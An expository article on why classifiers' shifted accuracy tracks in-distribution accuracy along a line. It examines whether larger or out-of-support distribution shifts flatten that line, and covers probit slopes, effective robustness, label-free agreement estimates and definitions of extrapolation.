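# Shift size and the slope of the accuracy line: interpolation versus extrapolation

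## The accuracy line and the claim about shift size

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, such as species names to photographs of animals. Developers usually test a classifier on new examples from the same source as its training data, and the share it labels correctly is its *in-distribution accuracy*. In use, it will also receive inputs from other sources, such as photographs from a different camera or tissue slides from a different hospital. This change of source is a *distribution shift*, and the classifier's accuracy on the shifted inputs is its *shifted accuracy*, which is usually lower.

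When researchers test many classifiers on the same pair of datasets and plot shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, the points often fall near a straight line, called the *accuracy line*. Ordinary work on in-distribution accuracy also improves accuracy on the shifted data if this line is steep, but has almost no effect there if it is flat.

A natural guess is that the accuracy line stays steep while the shifted inputs lie within the range of the training data and flattens once the classifiers must extrapolate beyond it.

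### How researchers draw the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) train a set of models on one dataset, varying the architecture, random seed, amount of training data and other factors. They test every model on held-out data from the training source and on data from another source. They then plot one point per model, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the other source on the vertical axis.

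An early example comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). They copied the original collection process as closely as they could, and accuracy still dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drops were orderly, though. On CIFAR-10 this formula roughly gives a model's new accuracy:

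new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

For a network that scored 95.9% on the original test set, the formula predicts 89.4% on the new one, and the network actually scored 89.7%. The *slope* is 1.69, so each additional point of original accuracy goes with about 1.7 more points on the new test set. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11.

Those are *raw slopes*, measured on plain percentage axes. Miller and colleagues, like many later researchers, use the *probit scale*, which plots each accuracy at its value under the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches the axis near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% sits at 0, 80% at 0.84, 95% at 1.64 and 99% at 2.33, so the range from 95% to 99% takes up about as much room as the range from 50% to 75%. Models' accuracies usually follow a line more closely on these axes, but the slope also changes. For example, if two models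 score 80% and 95% in-distribution and 70% and 82% on shifted data, the raw slope between them is 0.8 and the *probit slope* is about 0.49.

The claim about extrapolation concerns *covariate shift*, a change in how often different inputs occur while the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose one wildlife reserve's cameras take 90% of their photographs by day and the rest at night, while a second reserve's take 30% by day. A model that correctly labels 95% of day photographs and 70% of night photographs scores 92.5% at the first reserve and 77.5% at the second, even though its accuracy on each kind of photograph is the same at both.

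In this example, the first reserve could have produced every kind of photograph the second one did. The *support* of the training data is the set of inputs the training source can produce. The shift stays inside that set, so it is an *in-support shift*. If the first reserve's cameras had never worked at night, the second reserve's night photographs would make it an *out-of-support shift*, and the models would have to extrapolate.

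### Scatter and effective robustness

How closely the points follow the line is separate from how steep the line is. The usual measure of closeness is R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the fitted line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point lies on the line. The invented numbers below show how closeness and steepness can vary independently. Three models have in-distribution accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and each row gives a different set of accuracies on shifted data.

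| Shifted accuracies (%) | Raw slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 45, 70, 65 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 50, 52, 54 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 45, 62, 49 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The second row shows scatter at an unchanged slope. The third row shows *flattening*, where the points fit the line perfectly but higher accuracy on the original data brings almost no gain on the shifted data. In the fourth row, the points stray from their line by exactly as much as in the second, yet R² is far lower because a flat line leaves little variation to explain. A low R² alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the line has flattened or the points have spread out. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses working thresholds for R², counting values of at least 0.95 as strong and values of at most 0.75 as weak.

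A single model can also sit well above the line that the others form. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) define a model's *effective robustness* as its shifted accuracy minus what the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data, but it started much higher. Using the ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues as the baseline, the predicted shifted accuracies are 68.6% and 79.7%, so the models' effective robustness is +6.4 and −3.7 points.

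Real models seldom get that far from the line. Among the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, the main high-accuracy outliers on newly collected datasets were networks with much more training data than usual, and the examples they list gained only 1 to 2 points. One network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of the training set moves a model along the line without changing its effective robustness. Unlike the slope, which describes the whole collection of models, effective robustness describes a single model.

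### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues found that a pattern seen on rebuilt test sets holds more generally. Their study covered more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations, with methods ranging from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to modern neural networks. The table gives most of their main fits, on probit axes.

| Training data | What differs in the shifted data | R² | Models |
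|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog (from CIFAR-10-C) | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | Later years, worst-scoring region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects (YCB-Objects) | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
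| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam-WILDS), networks pretrained on ImageNet | Camera traps absent from training | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same, networks trained from scratch | Camera traps absent from training | 0.536 | 63 |

Within a dataset pair, the line barely depended on how a model reached its accuracy. Training for longer, changing the regularisation, or training on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line without shifting it.

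The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of breast-tissue images whose shifted data come from a hospital not included in training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had shifted accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, especially Gaussian noise, also gave a poor fit.

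Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited the leading benchmarks for distribution shift in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that most still show an accuracy line. They consider this a defect of the benchmarks because they think a good test of robustness should penalize models for using *spurious* cues, which predict the label in the training data but mislead elsewhere. They expect the line to disappear on such a test.

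The accuracy line for a whole test set can also hide subsets with the opposite trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower shifted accuracy. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation across models was 0.86 for the full set of about 71,000 images and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. The search looks for negative correlations, so finding some is expected, but they scored the subsets on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. This complicates the claim about shift size, since one slope may average over groups of inputs that behave in opposite ways.

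### What theory had led people to expect

Older theory does connect accuracy with the size of a shift, only in a different way. Its standard results have the form

|in-distribution accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ d

where d is a distance between the two distributions. If d is 20 percentage points, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy may score anywhere from 70% to 100% on the shifted data, and one with 80% anywhere from 60% to 100%. A steep line fits inside those limits, and so does a flat one, a falling one or a shapeless cloud. As Miller and colleagues point out, such a bound makes shifted accuracy predictable only when d is small and the two accuracies nearly coincide. Their plots show shifted accuracies that are highly predictable and still far below the in-distribution ones. They offer a simple Gaussian model in which a line does appear, with a slope that depends on the shift.

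Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, came closer to explaining the line. They start by observing that models make similar mistakes, so a stronger model nearly always gets an input right if a weaker model does. Among 66 ImageNet models, the probability that the weaker model of a pair was right and the stronger one wrong was always below 9%, and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. They then measure the shift by how much it changes the probability of each pattern of successes and failures among any three models.

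If the models are similar and the shift is small in this sense, the points must lie near a line. Suppose three models have in-distribution accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the shift is as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. If each stronger model gets right everything that the weaker ones do, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. If their mistakes are independent, it could be 16 points away. A theorem from 2020 therefore already involved the size of the shift, but it limits the scatter about the line and not the slope.

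### The claim in print

A version of the claim that does concern the shape of the plot appears in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022). Teney and colleagues interpret plots from *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* by Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared accuracies on 172 pairs of datasets. Only some of the pairs produced a rising line. On others, the points formed a vertical line (similar in-distribution accuracies but very different accuracies under shift), a horizontal line close to zero accuracy, or no pattern.

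Teney and colleagues attribute a rising line to a mild shift, and a horizontal line at low accuracy to a shift so severe that nothing learned in training carries over. They attribute vertical lines and shapeless clouds to training data that do not determine which cues a model should use. They add a fifth shape, a falling line, which occurs when the training data favour a misleading cue. In the conference version of the paper, Teney, Lin and colleagues give an example pair for each of the shapes found by Wenzel and colleagues. Two of these pairs come from DomainNet, which shows the same classes of object in several visual styles. Going from clip art to sketches gives a rising line, and going from infographics to quick drawings gives a horizontal one.

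Teney and colleagues support this ordering with an argument and a sketch. They reason that a larger shift makes more of the useful cues in the training data misleading, until at the extreme hardly any help on the shifted data. This is plausible, but they compute no distance between any two datasets, and they call the ordering "rather informal" themselves. They also added the words *mild* and *severe*, since Wenzel and colleagues described the horizontal line only as a lack of transfer. The claim risks being circular, because if a flat line is the only sign that a shift is severe, it cannot also be evidence that severe shifts flatten lines.

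Teney and colleagues measured a falling line on Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of existing networks many times, and within most groups of models, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. They found falling patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets. The pattern depended heavily on which models they included. When they kept only models with the same number of training passes and pooled the groups, the falling line became vertical.

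Their scheme also differs somewhat from the claim that the slope declines steadily. The two match only at the ends, where the line rises for the mildest shifts and is flat for the most extreme. In between, the points may scatter or the line may slope downwards, so a study that looked only for gradual flattening could miss much of what they describe.

### Three premises

The claim combines three premises, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

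1. In-support shifts keep the line steep.
2. Extrapolation flattens it.
3. The slope falls as the measured size of the shift grows.

Premise 1 is somewhat intuitive, since a model that has learned the training data better should do better on a different mixture of the same inputs. But misleading cues could make it false. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a few stand on sand, a test set of cows on sand is in-support, yet a model that relies on the grass may gain in-distribution accuracy while losing accuracy on the test set. Teney and colleagues make the related point that adding training data can cover more of the support, but the coverage stays uneven and the misleading cue remains.

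Testing premise 2 requires deciding which shifts are out-of-support, and the usual names for shifts are only a rough guide. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) classes covariate shift as typically in-support, and problems in which the test data come from an entirely new domain as nearly always out-of-support. A flat stretch can also have other causes. ImageNet-A, another test set in the study by Taori and colleagues, contains only photographs that one particular network misclassified. Models weaker than that network score near chance on it, and stronger models improve steeply, so the plot bends at that network's accuracy.

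Premise 3 requires a measure of shift size that does not come from the accuracies. It is also logically separate from the other two premises. A shift can be large and stay within the support of the training data, as when the share of night photographs goes from 10% to 90%, or small and fall outside it, as when photographs are slightly darker than any in the training data. If the slope drops suddenly at the edge of the support, premises 1 and 2 could both be true while a plot of slope against shift size shows no steady decline.

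## What the slope measures and how the axes change it

The slope measures how steep the accuracy line is, so it is the obvious way to test whether bigger shifts flatten the line. But its value depends on the axes and on which models the researchers plot. It is also easy to confuse with three other properties of the plot: the average accuracy drop, the scatter of the points about the line, and the *intercept*, which is the line's height where the horizontal coordinate is zero.

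### Slope, intercept, drop and scatter

In this invented example, three models have in-distribution accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and each row describes a different shift.

| Shift | Shifted accuracies (%) | Raw slope | Intercept | Average drop (points) | Largest distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60, 70, 80 | 1.0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| More scatter | 62, 66, 82 | 1.0 | −10 | 10 | 4 |
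| Lower line | 50, 60, 70 | 1.0 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Flatter line | 65, 70, 75 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Extra scatter does not change the other three quantities. Lowering the line doubles the drop without changing the slope, so a bigger drop alone is not evidence of flattening. Flattening can also leave the average drop unchanged, as it does here, because the weakest model gains as much as the strongest loses.

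The average drop also depends on which models are in the plot:

average drop = (1 − slope) × average in-distribution accuracy − intercept

On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, models with about 85% in-distribution accuracy lose 14 points under the shift, and models with about 95% lose 7. Testing only the stronger models would make the shift look half as damaging as testing only the weaker ones, even though both groups are on the same line.

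Recht and colleagues also showed that the drop in accuracy is sensitive to details of the test set. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how often annotators had matched each photograph to its label. Average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 percentage points relative to the original test set. On all three versions, the models' accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against their original accuracies.

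### Converting a probit slope into a raw slope

Let x be a model's in-distribution accuracy, y its shifted accuracy, and z the probit value of x. If the accuracy line on probit axes has slope s and intercept b, then

y = Φ(sz + b)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Since x = Φ(z), dividing the derivative of y with respect to z by that of x gives the raw slope at that point:

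raw slope = s · exp((z² − (sz + b)²) / 2)

If the line passes through 50% on both axes, b is zero and this becomes

raw slope = s · exp((1 − s²)z² / 2)

If s = 0.7, a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy has z = 0.84, so its shifted accuracy is Φ(0.59), or about 72%, and the slope on percentage axes at that point is 0.84. A model with 95% in-distribution accuracy has z = 1.64 and a shifted accuracy of about 87.5%, and the slope there is 1.40. The line is straight on probit axes but curved on percentage axes, where it is shallower than the diagonal at 80% and steeper at 95%.

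The next table applies the formula to a range of probit slopes.

| Probit slope s | Raw slope at 80% | Raw slope at 95% | Raw slope at 99% | Shifted accuracy of a 95% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 90.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.43 | 3.39 | 83.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 3.88 | 74.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 2.69 | 62.9% |

As s falls from 1, the raw slope falls with it for a model at 80% in-distribution accuracy, but at 95% the raw slope rises first. For a fixed z, the formula reaches its maximum at s = 1/z, which is below 1 only when z is above 1, or when in-distribution accuracy is above about 84%. For such models, the raw slope rises as s falls from 1 to 1/z, then drops towards zero. At 95% the peak is at s = 0.61, and the raw slope returns to 1 only when s is about 0.29, by which point the model has lost 27 points of accuracy.

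So "steep" and "flattened" can both correctly describe the same data. For models around 95% accuracy, a drop in the probit slope from 1.0 to 0.4 is severe flattening, but on percentage axes the line gets slightly steeper.

The intercept has a similar effect. If the shift lowers the line but leaves the probit slope at 1, the raw slope at 95% is 2.0 with b = −0.5 and 3.1 with b = −1. Raw slopes can therefore rise with severity, as they do on one corruption benchmark, even if the probit slope stays constant or falls.

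Both slopes are valid. The raw slope is useful in practice because it gives the points of shifted accuracy that come with one more point in-distribution. The probit slope is a single number for the whole line, and the fit is usually closer on probit axes. Miller and colleagues report that R² rises from 0.98 on percentage axes to 1.0 on probit axes for both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2. The probit slope seems the better default for the claim about extrapolation, because a raw slope partly reflects how accurate the models were to begin with. Rescaling does not straighten every plot, though. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) documents nonlinear relations between models' accuracies on different subpopulations of a dataset, and a single slope describes such a plot poorly on any axes.

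### The slopes of CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2

Several groups have fitted lines on different axes to CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the test sets rebuilt by Recht and colleagues, which makes these sets useful for seeing how the axes change the slope. Recht and colleagues give slopes for raw accuracy, and *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, gives probit slopes. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the *logit* scale, which plots an accuracy a at ln(a/(1 − a)) and stretches the ends of the axis much as the probit scale does.

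| Axes | CIFAR-10.1: slope | CIFAR-10.1: intercept | ImageNet-V2: slope | ImageNet-V2: intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.69 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) | −72.7 points | 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19) | −20.2 points |
| Probit | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.946 | −0.309 |
| Logit | 0.832 | −0.474 | 0.923 | −0.490 |

Both slopes are above 1 on percentage axes and below 1 on probit and logit axes. CIFAR-10.1 has by far the steeper line on percentage axes but the flatter one on the other two, so the choice of axes reverses the ranking of the two shifts by slope.

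The three fits make nearly the same predictions. For a CIFAR-10 model at 95% accuracy, they give shifted accuracies of 87.9%, 87.9% and 87.8%. Putting the probit values into the conversion formula gives a raw slope of 1.64 at that point, close to the 1.69 that Recht and colleagues measured. For an ImageNet model at 75%, the formula gives 1.13, against a measured 1.11. The reversal thus comes mostly from the models' accuracies, since CIFAR-10 models cluster above 90% and ImageNet models well below it.

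Taori and colleagues also use logit axes for ImageNet-V2. They fit the line only to the 78 models in their collection with standard training and no technique meant to improve robustness, and report an R² of 1.00.

The choice of axes also changes effective robustness once a model lies outside the range of the fit. Taori and colleagues' hypothetical model, which falls from 90% to 76%, lies 3.7 points below the raw ImageNet line in the table but 6.3 points below the logit line. The ImageNet models of Recht and colleagues reached at most 83%, so both lines are extrapolations at 90%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a variant in which the vertical axis is a model's average accuracy over several shifted versions of ImageNet. This gives a single slope, which may not match the slope for any individual shift.

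### Chance accuracy and the ceiling

A model that guesses at random among K equally common classes scores about 1/K on both datasets, so if the accuracy line extends down to such models, it has to pass near (1/K, 1/K). The CIFAR-10 lines in *Agreement-on-the-Line* pass near this point. At an in-distribution accuracy of 10%, which is chance with ten classes, the fits for CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, artificial fog and artificial snow all predict an out-of-distribution accuracy between 9.7% and 10.3%.

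If one end of a line is fixed at chance on probit axes, the line can only get lower at the top by getting flatter. The accuracy drop of one good model is then enough to calculate the slope, so a finding that "the slope falls as the shift grows" may only restate that accuracy falls as the shift grows. With two classes, the fixed point is 50%, which is the case b = 0 in the formula above.

Chance accuracy also acts as a floor. With many classes it is close to zero, where percentage axes compress differences between models. Suppose a 1,000-class problem has a severe shift, with b = −3 and a probit slope of 1. Models with 50% and 80% accuracy before the shift then have shifted accuracies of 0.13% and 1.5%. The line between them looks flat on percentage axes, with a slope of under 0.05, but on probit axes its slope is still 1, the same as with no shift. The weaker model's 0.13% is also barely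 above the chance level of 0.1%, so a small test set could not distinguish it from guessing.

Real plots often bend near chance accuracy, as on ImageNet-A, where chance is 0.5%. Above the bend, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues fit a separate line to each part. Miller and colleagues added some very weak models to the ImageNet plots, including nearest neighbours and a linear classifier. These models stayed fairly near the line on ImageNet-V2 but not on ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in varied poses and settings.

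The raw and probit lines make different predictions near 100% accuracy. For a model with perfect in-distribution accuracy, the raw line for CIFAR-10.1 predicts a shifted accuracy of 96.3%, which leaves a gap of 3.7 points, while the probit line predicts 100%. Few models are accurate enough to test which line is right.

The probit scale also magnifies noise near the ceiling. On a test set of 2,000 images, going from 99.0% to 99.5% takes 10 more correct answers but covers the same distance on the axis as going from 50% to 60%, which takes about 200.

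### Which models are in the plot

A line that is straight on probit axes is curved on percentage axes, so the raw slope depends on the models' accuracy range. On the probit fit for CIFAR-10.1, the raw slope is about 1.2 at 85% accuracy and 2.2 at 98%. Two groups studying the same shift, one with older models and one with newer ones, could report raw slopes that differ by nearly a factor of two.

On any axes, random error in the in-distribution accuracies biases the fitted slope towards zero, and the bias is stronger when the models span a narrow range of accuracies. Suppose the true accuracies lie around 90% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured score has an independent sampling error from a 2,000-image test set. Ordinary regression would then estimate a true slope of 1.0 as about 0.69, or as 0.98 if the standard deviation were 5 points. In practice, researchers score all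 models on the same images, so the models share much of this error and the effect is probably smaller.

The in-distribution test set alone can create a narrow range of accuracies. An early version of iWildCam-WILDS, a dataset of camera-trap photographs, split images at random between training and testing. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so near-copies of training photographs ended up in the test set. When Miller and colleagues plotted pretrained models on this version, most bunched together at high in-distribution accuracy and spread out vertically. The later version splits the photographs by date, and the pretrained models follow a line. Both versions used new cameras for the shifted data, so the change in the plot came mainly from the in-distribution accuracies on the horizontal axis.

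Pooling families of models can raise or lower the slope. Suppose models trained from scratch score 60% and 70% on the original data and 40% and 50% on the shifted data, while pretrained models score 75% and 85% on the original data and 65% and 75% on the shifted data. Each family has a raw slope of 1.0, but one line fitted to all four points has a slope of 1.46. If the pretrained models had instead scored 45% and 55% on the shifted data, the pooled slope would be 0.54, which would look like flattening even though each family's slope would still be 1.0.

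Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models and models trained from scratch follow different lines on iWildCam. *Agreement-on-the-Line* treats their trends as the same and reports a single probit slope of 0.700, with an R² of 0.738.

Partly trained models raise the same difficulty. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* tracks pretrained networks as they train on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Midway through training they are above the line for CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet-V2, and by the end they have returned to it. As they return, their shifted accuracy improves more slowly than the line predicts, so a plot with many such checkpoints would have a lower slope over that range. Networks trained from scratch stay on the line throughout.

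When the points scatter widely, the slope also depends on the direction of the regression. In the probit fit for Camelyon17, the tissue dataset with a new hospital, predicting shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy gives a slope of 0.373, with an R² of 0.263. Predicting in-distribution accuracy from shifted accuracy and drawing the line on the same plot gives a slope of 1.42, which is the first slope divided by R². For CIFAR-10.1, where R² is 0.999, the two slopes are 0.842 and 0.843. A low slope with a low R² is therefore weak evidence of flattening.

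### Estimating the slope without labels

Measuring shifted accuracy requires correct labels for the shifted data, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues found that the slope can often be estimated without them. They use the *agreement* between two models, the share of inputs to which both give the same label, right or wrong. Each pair of models has one agreement on the original data and another on the shifted data, so a pair can be plotted as a point, just as a single model can.

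When the accuracy line was strong, the agreement points also fell on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. The table gives the probit slopes and the average error from using agreement to predict each model's shifted accuracy.

| Shift | Slope from accuracy | Slope from agreement | R² of accuracy line | Prediction error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 1.30 |
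| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 3.93 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 1.32 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 5.47 |

The simplest version of the method fits the agreement line and applies its slope and intercept to a model's in-distribution accuracy. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, while the accuracy line gives 87.9%.

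The version behind the errors in the table also uses each model's own agreement with the others. For every pair of models it sets up the equation

average shifted accuracy = shifted agreement + s × (average in-distribution accuracy − in-distribution agreement)

with all quantities on the probit scale and s taken from the agreement line. The only unknowns are the shifted accuracies, one per model. With three or more models there are at least as many equations as unknowns, and least squares gives the estimates. Saved checkpoints from a single training run can stand in for separate models, with average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

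The reason this works is not obvious. Two bad models can agree often by making the same mistakes, and the definition of agreement does not require it to change with a shift in the way accuracy does. The match in slopes also seems specific to neural networks. Baek and colleagues tested random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods on CIFAR-10 with fog. The accuracies of these models lay on the same line as those of the neural networks, but their agreement lines generally had different slopes and intercepts.

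The method is also unreliable where the accuracy line is weak, as on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which adapts the method to large pretrained models, identifies SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, as another case without a reliable accuracy line. A user can at least detect this problem in advance, because the agreement points also scatter on these shifts.

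CIFAR-10.2 is more worrying because its two lines fit almost perfectly, yet their slopes differ by 0.07. To check whether such gaps could be chance, Baek and colleagues recomputed the difference on 1,000 random subsets of ten models. Among the six shifts with strong lines, CIFAR-10.2 was the only one whose 95% interval excluded zero. At 95% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line overestimates accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 by about 4 points. A gap of 0.07 is about as large as the difference between the accuracy slopes of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, so label-free slopes could reveal a large flattening but not a small one.

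## When a shift counts as extrapolation

To test whether extrapolation flattens the accuracy line, researchers need a rule for deciding which inputs lie beyond the training data. They use several rules, which often classify the same input differently.

### The support of a distribution

An input belongs to the support of a distribution if every neighbourhood around it has positive probability. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines a shift as out-of-support if some set of inputs has positive probability in the test distribution and zero probability in the training distribution.

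Some in-support shifts come with a guarantee. If no input becomes more than κ times as likely as it was in training, and its correct label stays the same, then

shifted error ≤ κ × in-distribution error

because each mistake counts at most κ times as heavily as before. When the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 70%, as in the earlier example of two wildlife reserves, κ is 7. The model in that example mislabels 7.5% of photographs at the first reserve, so it can mislabel at most 52.5% at the second. The actual figure is 22.5%. The bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero along with the in-distribution error, so a model that is perfect on the original data must also be perfect on the shifted data. Out-of-support shifts have no such bound. A model can be perfect on the original data and wrong on every new input.

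### Working definitions

In practice, researchers have a finite training set and not the distribution behind it, so they need a stand-in for the support.

A common choice is the *convex hull* of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In one dimension, it is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. In two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

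Another option is to check whether each known factor, such as size or angle, stays within its training range. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) splits images by their factors in three ways. The *composition* split leaves certain combinations of familiar values out of training, *interpolation* leaves out values between the training values, and *extrapolation* leaves out all values above a threshold. The training and test sets never overlap, so all three splits, including interpolation, are out-of-support by the exact definition.

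A third stand-in uses distance. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026), which deals with whole tasks instead of single inputs, treats a task as out-of-support if it is farther than a chosen ε from every training task.

These rules give different answers even in two dimensions. Suppose objects vary in size and brightness, each on a scale starting at 0. The training objects fill three groups: small and dark (0 to 2 on both scales), small and bright (size 0 to 2, brightness 8 to 10), and large and dark (size 8 to 10, brightness 0 to 2).

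| New object (size, brightness) | Support | Convex hull | Factor ranges | Within 3 units of a training object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | inside | inside | inside | yes |
| 5, 5 | outside | inside | inside | no |
| 9, 9 | outside | outside | inside | no |
| 12, 1 | outside | outside | outside | yes |

*Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on environmental statistics, warns that parts of the convex hull may contain little or no data, as the second row illustrates. The last object is outside by the first three rules, but it is closer to the training data than either of the two objects above it.

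Schott and colleagues' results suggest which boundaries affect real models. They used 17 approaches to train more than 2,000 models to predict the factors behind an image. On their most realistic dataset, photographs of objects on a robotic finger, performance dropped sharply on all three splits (composition, interpolation and extrapolation). On one set of simple rendered scenes, the models partly succeeded at composition and interpolation but still failed at extrapolation. When a factor's value lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside the range, closer to the training average, but they usually still got the other factors right.

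Netanyahu and colleagues call the third object in the table, which is large and bright, *out-of-combination* because each value is familiar but the pair is new. They treat this as a special case of out-of-support shift and show that it is sometimes solvable. Suppose the quantity to predict is a function of size multiplied by a function of brightness. If it equals 2 for small dark objects, 6 for small bright ones and 4 for large dark ones, it must equal 6 × 4 / 2 = 12 for large bright ones. Their theorem covers sums of such products. Without some structure of this kind, the three known values don't determine the fourth.

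### Why the convex hull fails in high dimensions

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as predicting on a point outside the convex hull of the training data. It argues that above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies inside the hull. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

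A new point can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when it comes from the same distribution. Suppose 50,000 training points and one new point are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The new point lies about √d units from the origin, or 55 units if d is 3,072. The training points' positions along the direction of the new point are ordinary standard normal values, and the furthest is typically only a little past 4. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, so none lies further in that direction than the furthest training point, and the new point is outside. The number of training points needed to enclose it grows exponentially with d.

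Balestriero and colleagues cite an exact threshold for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) recounts Efron's observation that the chance that the last of n random points lies outside the hull of the others equals the expected share of the n points that are corners of the hull of the full set. This is because any of the points could equally have been the last to arrive. Few points are corners in a two-dimensional scatter plot, but almost all are in thousands of dimensions.

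The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, so it can be large even if real images occupy only a low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, and the number still grew exponentially. They also tested the internal features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The hull of the CIFAR training images contained 92% of the test images when they used 10 of the 512 features, 21% with 20 and none with 30.

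Under the hull definition, nearly every ordinary test image is an extrapolation even without a shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted this consequence. The hull of pixel values is therefore useless for testing the claim about slopes, because it puts mild and severe shifts in the same category. Balestriero and colleagues call for better geometric definitions.

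Checking the range of each pixel has the opposite problem. If 3,072 coordinates vary independently, a new point has about an 88% chance of falling within the range of 50,000 training points on every coordinate. But an image of random static can also fall within all of those ranges. Ranges are more informative for meaningful factors such as size or angle, but researchers seldom know these for real photographs.

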